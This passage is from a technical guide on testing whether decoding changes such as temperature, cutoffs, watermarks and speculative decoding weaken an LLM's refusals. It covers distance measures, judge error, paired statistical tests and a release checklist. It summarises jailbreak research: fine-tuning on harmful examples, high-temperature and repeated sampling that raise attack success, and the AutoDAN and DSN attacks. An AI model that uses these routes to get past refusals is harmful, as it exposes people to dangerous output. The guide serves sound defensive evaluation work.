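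The main reason is averaging. When a small change to the logits doubles in size, total variation doubles but KL quadruples, so a few badly affected tokens can dominate the mean KL. In the refusal example, the whole change is at one token. If instead all 200 positions had a 0.98 to 0.02 split and the leading token lost 0.4 percentage points at each, the mean KL would again be 0.0004, but the mean total variation would be about eight times as large as in the refusal example.

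This matters most when an evaluator compares figures from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of altered copies with clearly different numbers of flips. When the models and texts differed, KL misranked 10.8% of the pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. When the model and text were the same, KL misranked only 0.2%. An operator who compares two settings of one model on one set of prompts could therefore use either measure, as long as no cutoff makes KL infinite.

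These results come from changing the model rather than the sampler. Felicio changed the weights or the stored intermediate results that a model reuses as it writes, and always gave the original and the changed copy the same decoding settings. One check varied the temperature from 0.25 to 2, but used the same temperature for both. If only the new system's temperature changes, there are no flips however large the total variation is, so the ratio of 1.05 can't hold.

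A version for samplers would need a different definition of a changed decision. Total variation (TV) provides one, because it is the lowest rate at which two samplers can disagree when they share random numbers. In the example, that rate is 10.5%. Comparing independent draws from the two decoders would overstate the change, because independent draws can differ even when the decoder is the same. Draws from the old and new decoders differ 14% of the time, while two draws from the old decoder differ 3.9% of the time. TV also determines the speed of exact speculative decoding, which accepts a drafted token with probability 1 − TV, where TV is measured between the draft and target models.

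It would also need evidence about refusals. A researcher could apply many temperatures, cutoffs, watermark keys and lossy rules to a range of models, measure total variation over the opening tokens on harmful prompts, and then test on new prompts whether this measurement predicts the change in the refusal rate. Felicio's study examines individual tokens but not their effects on complete answers.

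### A measurement for decoding changes

An operator who can see the model's logits can easily calculate total variation at chosen positions without waiting for such a study.

The prompts should include harmful requests, borderline ones and, to detect overrefusal, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Plainly harmful requests alone may show little change. For example, if a response has only two possible openings, doubling the temperature lowers a refusal probability of 99.99% to 99%, but one of 90% to 75%.

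For each prompt, the evaluator runs the network once and applies each decoder's full procedure to the same logits. This includes the temperature, any cutoff and any watermark bias, in the order the live service applies them. Comparing the raw logits would give a distance of zero for every decoding change. For lossy speculative decoding, the calculation also needs the draft model's probabilities and the acceptance rule, because the output distribution matches neither model's exactly.

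For a watermarked decoder, the distance depends on whether you average over keys before or after measuring it. With the standard Gumbel watermark, averaging first gives a distance of zero. With a fixed key and context, the distance in the refusal example is 0.02 if the decoder picks "I" and 0.98 if it picks "Sure", and the mean over keys is 0.039. A service that uses one key should measure the distance for that key.

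At the first position, this calculation has no sampling noise. If a new decoder raises the chance of a compliant opening from 0.01% to 1%, ten sampled answers would contain one only about 10% of the time, but the probabilities show the increase immediately.

Later positions require some text for both decoders to continue. A natural choice is to sample replies from the old decoder and average the total variation at each position separately:

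$$\overline{\mathrm{TV}}(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_k} \mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}),\; q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, and S_k is the set of replies with at least k tokens. *SAVeR²*, the training method for reasoning models, uses the same kind of average with KL in place of total variation, and plots safety prompts and general prompts separately. Its trained model stays far from the base model throughout its replies to safety prompts but close to it on general ones, a difference that a single average over both would obscure.

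Qi and colleagues have already measured distance by position to study lost refusals. They trained a safe Llama model on 100 harmful examples and compared it with the original every few steps. After six steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. Their experiment changed the weights, but the opening tokens matter for the same reason when the decoder changes. The first refusal word usually appears within about 20 tokens, so the first 20 positions seem a reasonable range to report.

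The result depends on the text used to compare the decoders. If the old decoder nearly always refuses, its replies will provide little information about what the new decoder does after an opening such as "Sure". The evaluator can add a second curve, measured along compliant answers written in advance. The set of replies also changes as k increases, because short refusals drop out. A rise at later positions may therefore come from the longer replies that remain rather than from a greater effect of the decoder.

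### The probability of starting a refusal

The evaluator should report the probability of starting a refusal beside the distance, because it shows whether refusals have become more or less likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of overrefusal, calculates it by listing common openings, such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical", and adding up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S}\; \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

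S is the list of openings, and the product multiplies the probabilities of an opening's tokens. For a comparison of decoders, P should be the probability after each decoder's adjustments. The list shouldn't contain both an opening and a longer version of it, such as "I cannot" and "I cannot help", because the sum would count some replies twice.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the same sum but notes that it favours short openings, because each extra token lowers an opening's probability. Its alternative divides the log-probability of the most probable opening by that opening's length. This is fairer across languages, but it no longer gives the probability of a refusal. The bias should matter less when only the decoder changes and the model and list of openings stay the same, and the plain sum is easier to interpret.

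Sometimes the first token of a response is enough to identify a likely refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "I" as the sign of a refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, and "I" or "As" in Qwen3-8B. In the study's labelled answers to questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, these tokens opened most of the refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which in Llama's case usually began with "The" or "To". "I" would be a much worse sign of refusal on harmless small talk, so each new set of prompts needs its own check.

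Log-odds are useful when the refusal probability is close to 1. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds of refusal tokens against all other tokens at the first step in models that read images, and notes that this score shows subtle changes that a yes-or-no refusal rate misses. A fall in that probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 would hardly affect the number of refusals in a small test, but it halves the log-odds from 9.2 to 4.6.

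The refusal probability also helps explain a large distance. In the earlier example, where the decoder switches from "I cannot" to "I apologize", the summed refusal probability stays the same even though the total variation is 0.3. If the refusal probability falls by nearly as much as the total variation, almost all of the probability that moved went from refusals to non-refusals.

### What distance leaves out

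Distance has no direction. Nikolić and colleagues express this in a formula for any test with N yes-or-no results:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{\text{number of changed results} \times (2f - 1)}{N}$$

where f is the fraction of the changes that are improvements. Suppose a new decoder changes 25 labels in a test of 200 harmful prompts, with 23 refusals lost and 2 gained. Then f is 0.08 and the refusal rate falls by 10.5 percentage points. On borderline prompts, 25 changes could instead split 13 to 12 and move the rate by only half a point.

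In their tests on 69 compressed versions of two models, KL predicted the number of changed answers well but predicted f poorly. Over the full range, versions with a higher KL did worse on benchmarks, mainly because the most heavily compressed ones did badly on everything. Among versions close to the original, KL had no significant correlation with the benchmark score. When only one of two versions solved a programming problem, it was the one with the lower KL 42% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Felicio reports that two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL and nearly the same number of token flips on school mathematics, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

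These tests measured ability. Refusals may be more predictable, because a model that refuses 98% of the time has little room to improve, so most large changes will be for the worse. Even so, a distance is best used as a warning, which is how Dutta and colleagues describe their own measure.

Refusals take many forms. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Qwen3-8B apologizes in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, so a list of openings made for one model can fail on another from the same family. A high temperature also varies the wording within one model. When Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2.0, 43% of the samples left the greedy refusal's opening within four tokens, about six times the share of refusals that were lost.

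Howard and colleagues avoided the wording problem by training a simple classifier on the network's internal state at the end of the prompt. It predicted almost perfectly whether a model would refuse under greedy decoding. But the decoder hasn't acted at that point, so the classifier's output is the same for every decoder. The classifier could help find borderline prompts, but it can't measure the effect of a decoding change.

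Reasoning models need measurements in other places. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) sampled answers to harmful requests from two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Most answers began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. The probability of a refusal opening would therefore be close to zero under any decoder and would not help distinguish one decoder from another. Yet forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to begin its reasoning with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut its harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5%. Total variation at the first position may therefore still be informative, though its link to refusals is harder to interpret.

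The end of the reasoning can matter too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked signs of refusal in the internal states of several reasoning models. In some, the signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, while in others, including Qwen3's reasoning version, it hardly dropped or even rose. For reasoning models, an operator should measure the distance at the start of the reasoning, near its end and at the start of the answer.

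The last two measurements depend on the text the model has already generated. If both decoders start from reasoning generated with the old decoder, the comparison misses cases where reasoning generated with the new decoder would have led to a different decision. Detecting those cases requires sampling complete answers with the new decoder.

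## Scoring answers and deciding whether safety changed

Once both decoders have generated complete answers, an evaluator has to label the answers and decide whether the labels changed by more than chance. Switching judges can change the results more than a real regression would. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6% of them as compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 8.3% as compliance.

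### Six ways to score an answer

Refusal matching searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a success for the attacker. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it checks only wording. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and sent them to three models. Refusal matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model with stricter criteria gave 2.7%. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. A higher temperature can cause the same mistake by producing reworded refusals and gibberish, which refusal matching also counts as successes when they contain no stock phrase.

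A safety classifier is a model trained to label answers as harmful or harmless. An LLM judge is a general chat model that follows written instructions to do the same. Both assess content, but a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one.

Graded scores separate the two. StrongREJECT, the best known, asks a judge whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), the last two on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is

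$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does gibberish if it gets the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 and 4 scores 0.75, and one rated 2 and 3 scores 0.375. The score therefore suits high temperatures, where refusal matching counts gibberish as harm. But a convincing answer can be wrong, and a judge may not know what a dangerous answer to a particular request would have to contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that the lack of criteria specific to each request had led to misleading results.

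Reward models can reveal a general decline, as they did when Verma and colleagues strengthened a watermark, but they combine helpfulness, style and harm in one score. Truthfulness judges compare an answer with reference answers or look for errors in its reasoning. These judges need their own validation. Even the one that Rieff and colleagues checked against a physician was much more reliable on invented medical terms than on misused ones.

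The table matches these scores to the regressions that each decoding change can cause.

| Decoding change | Possible regression | Scores that can catch it | Scores that can miss it or mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature or looser cutoff | Lost refusals on some prompts | Safety classifier or LLM judge, with several answers per prompt | Refusal matching, which counts reworded refusals as harm; any average over prompts |
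| Higher temperature with a weak cutoff | Gibberish | Graded harm score, with a separate count of incoherent answers | Refusal matching, which counts gibberish as harm |
| Watermark | More harmful answers | Graded harm score, checked by people | Attack success rate from a single judge |
| Watermark | Overrefusal | Refusal labels on harmless prompts | Every harm score, since extra refusals look like safety |
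| Watermark | False statements | Truthfulness judge with reference answers | Refusal matching, safety classifiers and graded harm scores |
| Lossy speculative decoding | Lost refusals under jailbreaks | Safety classifier or LLM judge on jailbreak prompts | Reward model on ordinary prompts; coding and mathematics tests |
| Exact speculative decoding | Faulty implementation | Comparison of greedy texts, plus a check of the sampling probabilities | Any average rate, if the fault is rare |

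### Attack success can rise without more harm

The advice on watermarks comes mainly from *Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which tested six watermarks on four models with two jailbreak benchmarks, in a static setting and under two automated attacks, AutoDAN and DSN. Watermarking could raise the attack success rate reported by a judge, most of all with schemes that bias the logits, such as KGW. But often neither StrongREJECT nor human ratings showed that the watermarked answers did more to fulfil the harmful request.

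This weakens one part of the evidence on watermarks. Verma and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, to count unsafe answers, and many of their harmful prompts were attack prompts, so some of the extra unsafe answers may be judge errors. Their overrefusal and truthfulness results depend on other judgements, which Han and colleagues' finding doesn't address. The finding also doesn't rule out that watermarks cause harm, since "often" means that harm may have risen in some cases.

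Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge for lossy speculative decoding, but judge error is a less likely explanation for the extra jailbreaks they found. Most of these disappeared when they applied the exact rule to only the first few tokens, although the lossy rule still produced the rest of the text. If the style of lossy text had caused the judge's verdicts, this change should have made little difference.

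### What judge errors do to a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the harmful answers (its true positive rate) and a fraction FPR of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). On average, the measured attack success rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

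If TPR and FPR are the same for the old and new decoders, the measured change is the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR, so scoring errors can make a regression look smaller but can't create one.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. The HarmBench safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the running example's true rise of 10.5 percentage points in harmful answers would appear as a rise of about 8.5 points.

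A new decoder can distort the measured harm rate by changing how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose the true harm rate stays at 5%, but odd wording in the new decoder's answers raises the classifier's false positive rate from 16% to 20%. The measured harm rate then rises by 3.8 points. This is one possible explanation for Han and colleagues' result.

A judge can be equally accurate on two sets of answers and still produce different harm rates for them when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system but 90% and 30% on the second.

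Judges can also miss harmful answers. Gao tested three small chat models as judges, and they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers, though Gao didn't tune their instructions and larger judges may do much better. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal in front of a harmful answer and left the rest unchanged, the chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. A decoding change that made a model refuse and then comply could therefore improve its safety score from a chat-model judge, even if its answers were just as harmful.

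Gao recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. Precision depends on how common harm is, however. In Gao's data, about 45% of the answers were harmful and the classifier's precision was 83.5%. At a true harm rate of 5%, the same error rates would give a measured rate of 20% and a precision of only 24%. Multiplying the 20% by 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the truth. It is safer to solve Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for α:

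$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The evaluator should estimate the two error rates separately for each decoder, using human labels on that decoder's answers. Plain refusals are probably easier to label than the attacked answers in Gao's set, so the distortion in a typical test may be smaller.

The study most critical of judges, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced subset, four judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the study labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the clear refusals, which are easy to label, so the result applies to contested answers and not to a whole safety test.

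The same data are a reason not to treat StrongREJECT as the truth. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, harmful. (The paper gives the counts correctly but swaps the percentages.) The sample is extreme because one of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Still, the result makes the human ratings the stronger half of Han and colleagues' evidence. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because Schwinn and colleagues found that on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

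A judge can give identical answers different labels. Larsen's Claude judge, running at its default temperature, did this for 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen2.5 answers, compared with 0.4% for Llama. An evaluator can reduce this noise by running the judge at temperature zero and reusing its label whenever the text is identical. The evaluator should also use the same judge version and instructions for both decoders.

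### Scoring harmful and harmless prompts together

A decoder can seem safer just because it makes a model refuse more, as watermarking did with Phi-3-Mini. An evaluator therefore needs to include harmful and harmless prompts in the same run and score both with the same judge.

Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts have to stay separate, because combining them can hide a failure completely. For example, a model that refuses 98% of 500 harmful prompts and 2% of 500 harmless ones gives 500 refusals in total. If each reply has only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies, doubling the temperature lowers refusals of harmful prompts to 87.5% and raises refusals of harmless ones to 12.5%. The total is still 500, although both kinds of error are about six times as common.

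Comparing both rates also helps identify the cause. If refusals rise or fall on both harmful and harmless prompts, that suggests a general shift in caution, as under some watermarks. If refusals fall on harmful prompts and rise on harmless ones, the model has become worse at telling them apart. A flatter distribution would have this effect on a model that usually gets both right.

Prompt labels also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that an earlier benchmark had classed as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If an evaluator counts answers to such prompts as harm, a decoder that causes overrefusal will appear to improve safety.

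### Testing for a change in paired answers

The old and new decoders should answer the same prompts. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, and pairing removes that source of variation. Suppose that 1,000 harmful prompts give these results:

| | New decoder refuses | New decoder complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old decoder refuses | 920 | 30 |
| Old decoder complies | 12 | 38 |

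Compliance has risen from 5.0% to 6.8%, a net 1.8 points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 42 prompts whose label changed. If the decoders were equally safe, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b changes from refusal to compliance and c in the other direction, the probability of at least b is

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

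For 30 out of 42, this gives a p of 0.004, or 0.008 in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. Both are below 0.01. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 50 harmful answers in 1,000 with 68 in another 1,000 would get a two-sided p of about 0.09 and might dismiss the change as chance.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the one-sided version of this test for any change to how a model runs. Its experiments measured accuracy rather than safety, but the calculation is the same for refusals. Storing some of Llama-3.1-8B's intermediate results in a less precise format lowered accuracy on 25,282 benchmark questions by only 0.79 points, but the test gave a p-value of 0.00002. The paper estimates that ignoring the pairing typically makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

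The number of changed labels isn't evidence of damage by itself. Rerunning the same model with the same command changed 1.3% of the scores, and moving it to different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. Neither made the model significantly worse, because gains and losses nearly balanced. Sampling changes more scores, which adds noise to the test but doesn't bias it.

McNemar's test can miss a real shift when changes in the two directions balance, as can happen when the temperature rises. If 20 answers change from safe to unsafe and 20 change from unsafe to safe, the test detects no difference. An evaluator who cares about individual prompts has to sample several answers to each one under both decoders.

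Pooling different kinds of harm causes a similar problem. Kübler and colleagues address this with a second test, which finds the category with the most lopsided changes and uses simulation to estimate how lopsided the worst category would be by chance. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the worst-category test gave 0.014. An operator could run both tests, using categories such as malware, self-harm and fraud.

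McNemar's test also assumes that the prompts are independent. A fixed watermark key can break this assumption, which makes the p-value too small. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with several keys and treat each key, not each prompt, as one observation.

Only changed labels affect the test, so prompts that never change use compute without adding information. Kübler and colleagues ran their original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and dropped the benchmark questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half of the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the changes that two compressed versions caused. For safety, an evaluator might use this method to choose extra borderline prompts, but dropping the stable ones is riskier because a new decoder could break refusals that were completely reliable under the old one, and an operator would least expect those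 failures.

### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

A small test will usually find no significant difference, even when safety has changed. Suppose an evaluator uses 200 harmful prompts, and eight responses change from refusal to compliance while three change from compliance to refusal. The two-sided p-value is 0.23. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in harmful compliance runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.7, so the result doesn't rule out a serious regression. If operators released every change that passed such a test, those who tested on the fewest prompts would release the most changes.

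An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the harm rate changed by an unacceptable amount and requires evidence that it didn't. The operator first chooses a margin, Δ, the largest acceptable change. The test must then reject both the hypothesis that the harm rate rose by Δ or more and the hypothesis that it fell by Δ or more. At the 5% level, it does so when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. A small test fails to show equivalence because its interval is too wide.

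If the two decoders really have the same harm rate, p, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

The first constant comes from the 5% level and the second from the 80% chance of passing. With a harm rate of 5%, a margin of 3 points, and separate prompts for each decoder, n is about 900 per decoder. If both decoders answer the same prompts, the share of labels that change replaces 2p(1 − p). If that share is 4.2%, as in the example above, 400 prompts are enough. Reducing the margin to 1 point multiplies these numbers by nine, to about 8,100 and 3,600.

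An operator who only wants to rule out a rise in harm can use one side of the test, which requires about 650 separate prompts per decoder instead of 900. This is reasonable if another test covers overrefusal, because a fall in harmful answers is then welcome.

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin chosen. In the 1,000-prompt example, the 90% interval for the rise runs from 0.7 to 2.9 points. The rise is therefore statistically significant, but it also counts as "equivalent" within a 3-point margin, even though harmful compliance has increased by more than a third. At a starting rate of 2%, the same margin would allow harmful compliance to more than double. Operators should set the margin before they see the results, based on how many extra harmful answers they would accept.

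### Three criteria and a circular cutoff

Kadadekar combined an equivalence test with two other criteria to check speculative decoding at temperature zero. One is Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two rates that gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{new}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}}$$

A system passes if h is between −0.1 and 0.1 on every task and the rates are equivalent within 3 points. The pass is "strong" if at least 99.5% of the texts are also byte-identical, and "moderate" otherwise.

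For exact speculative decoding, comparing the paired texts is the best part of this design. The comparison can establish equivalence within 3 percentage points because almost none of the safety labels changed. The study was too small to establish this from separate refusal rates.

The cutoff of 0.1 is harder to defend. Kadadekar chose it after seeing the results, by multiplying the largest difference in refusal rates among 17 comparisons (0.024) by about four. Almost any data would pass a cutoff set from it in this way. If the largest difference had been 0.2, the cutoff would have been about 0.8.

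Kadadekar acknowledges the circularity and checks the cutoff by setting it with ten of the comparisons and testing it on the other seven. The cutoff was 0.097, and none of the seven exceeded it. But 16 of the 17 differences were exactly zero, so the seven were almost certain to pass. The check therefore provides little evidence about how the cutoff would perform on a decoder that does change the text.

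Kadadekar recommends that future users either calibrate on separate data or use a cutoff of 0.2, which Kadadekar calls conservative, although a higher cutoff is more lenient. At a starting harm rate of 5%, a cutoff of 0.1 allows a rise to 7.4%, and 0.2 allows 10.2%. The 1,000-prompt example has an h of 0.077, so with a paired equivalence test it would pass even the original criteria.

### How many answers to draw

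Larsen measured how often a small number of answers gives the same label as the majority of five, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Temperature | One answer per prompt | Three answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends sampling one answer per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. When a test pools answers from several temperatures, the verdict from ten answers matches the majority verdict from all 20 on 97.8% of prompts.

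These counts are a minimum because the smaller samples come from the same five answers that set the majority label, so agreement with fresh answers would be lower. A majority label also hides occasional harm, since a prompt that produces two harmful answers in five still counts as a refusal. Even after ten safe answers in a row, the chance of compliance on that prompt could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

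With a fixed budget of 1,000 answers, collecting one answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives a better estimate of the average harm rate than collecting ten answers to each of 100, because harm rates differ so much between prompts. Repeated answers are needed to find which individual prompts' harm rates have changed, and to measure any-of-k harm, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in k attempts.

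An operator should report any-of-k harm whenever users or the service itself can make repeated attempts, with k set to the number of attempts the service allows. Larsen found that when a model complied with a prompt at least once in 20 answers, the median number of attempts needed to get compliance was about two.

If the evaluator has drawn n answers to a prompt and m of them are harmful, an unbiased estimate of the chance of harm in k attempts is

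$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

One harmful answer in 20 gives 50% for k = 10. The evaluator calculates this for each prompt and then takes the average.

Any-of-k figures are comparable only if k is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize the comparison between the attack described earlier, which scored 89% with 392 answers per prompt, and a rival that scored 31% with one. To test the effect of repeated sampling alone, they drew 50 answers from Llama 2 7B at T = 2.0 for each of 160 unmodified prompts and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, though with a different judge.

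Sampling more answers per prompt also gives the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will flag at least one answer for about 10% of prompts whose answers are all safe when each prompt is sampled ten times, and for 63% when each is sampled a hundred times. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8. Refusal matching counted at least one success for every request, while their judge with StrongREJECT criteria counted at least one for only half of them. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged answers per prompt before concluding that the model has failed. Having a person read the flagged answers would be better still.

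When developers can choose their own temperature and top-p, testing a single configuration isn't enough. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose reporting the highest attack success rate across configurations, the mean, and the share of prompts that fail under at least one. In one of their tests, which varied the attack template and not the decoder, the most successful template worked on 69% of prompts, but at least one of the three worked on 88%. When the decoding settings vary, the share that fail under at least one also rises because more settings produce more answers per prompt, so a fair comparison uses the same number of answers from one setting.

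### An ordered release test

The order of the steps matters because cheap checks can catch a faulty decoder before anyone pays for thousands of labels, and because decisions made after seeing the results are easily biased by them.

1. Write down the decision rule. It should name the prompts, the judge and its version, the number of answers per prompt, the value of k, and separate margins for harmful compliance, overrefusal and false statements.

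2. Check the sampler on the servers that will run it. In the token-selection fault of August 2025, Anthropic found that the error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and that even switching on debugging tools could change it. The test should therefore cover the real hardware and a range of batch sizes. One useful check is that the most probable token always survives a top-p or top-k cutoff, which the faulty code sometimes violated. For exact speculative decoding, compare the greedy texts with the target model's, then check the token frequencies at the temperatures that users get.

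3. Measure total variation and the probability of a refusal over the opening tokens, on harmful and borderline prompts. A large loss of refusal probability is a reason to stop here. A small change is not a reason to skip the remaining steps.

4. Run the old decoder twice on the same prompts. The differences show how many labels change through sampling, rounding and judge noise, and therefore how many prompts the equivalence test will need.

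5. Run the old and new decoders on harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and questions with known answers. Use the full combination of settings that users will get, with several keys if there is a watermark.

6. Label all the answers with the same judge, without telling it which decoder wrote them. Then have people read every pair whose label changed, again without knowing the decoder. In the 1,000-prompt example, that is only 42 pairs. They should also read a random sample of the unchanged pairs, because the judge may have missed harm in both answers or in one of them.

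7. Apply McNemar's test and the equivalence test to each kind of error separately. If the confidence interval for any error extends beyond its margin, the decoder isn't ready for release. Where the interval also includes zero, the result is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more prompts, chosen in advance and not added one batch at a time until the test passes. If a rise is significant but within the margin, the operator should record it as a known cost of the change.

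8. Compare any-of-k harm under both decoders if the service allows repeated attempts, with the same k and with people checking the flagged answers.

9. Release the change to a small share of traffic and keep running the paired prompts on the live service. Anthropic adopted continuous evaluation on its production systems after the 2025 faults, along with tests designed to tell a working implementation from a broken one. The old decoder should remain available, so that the evaluator can still make the comparison and the operator can switch back.
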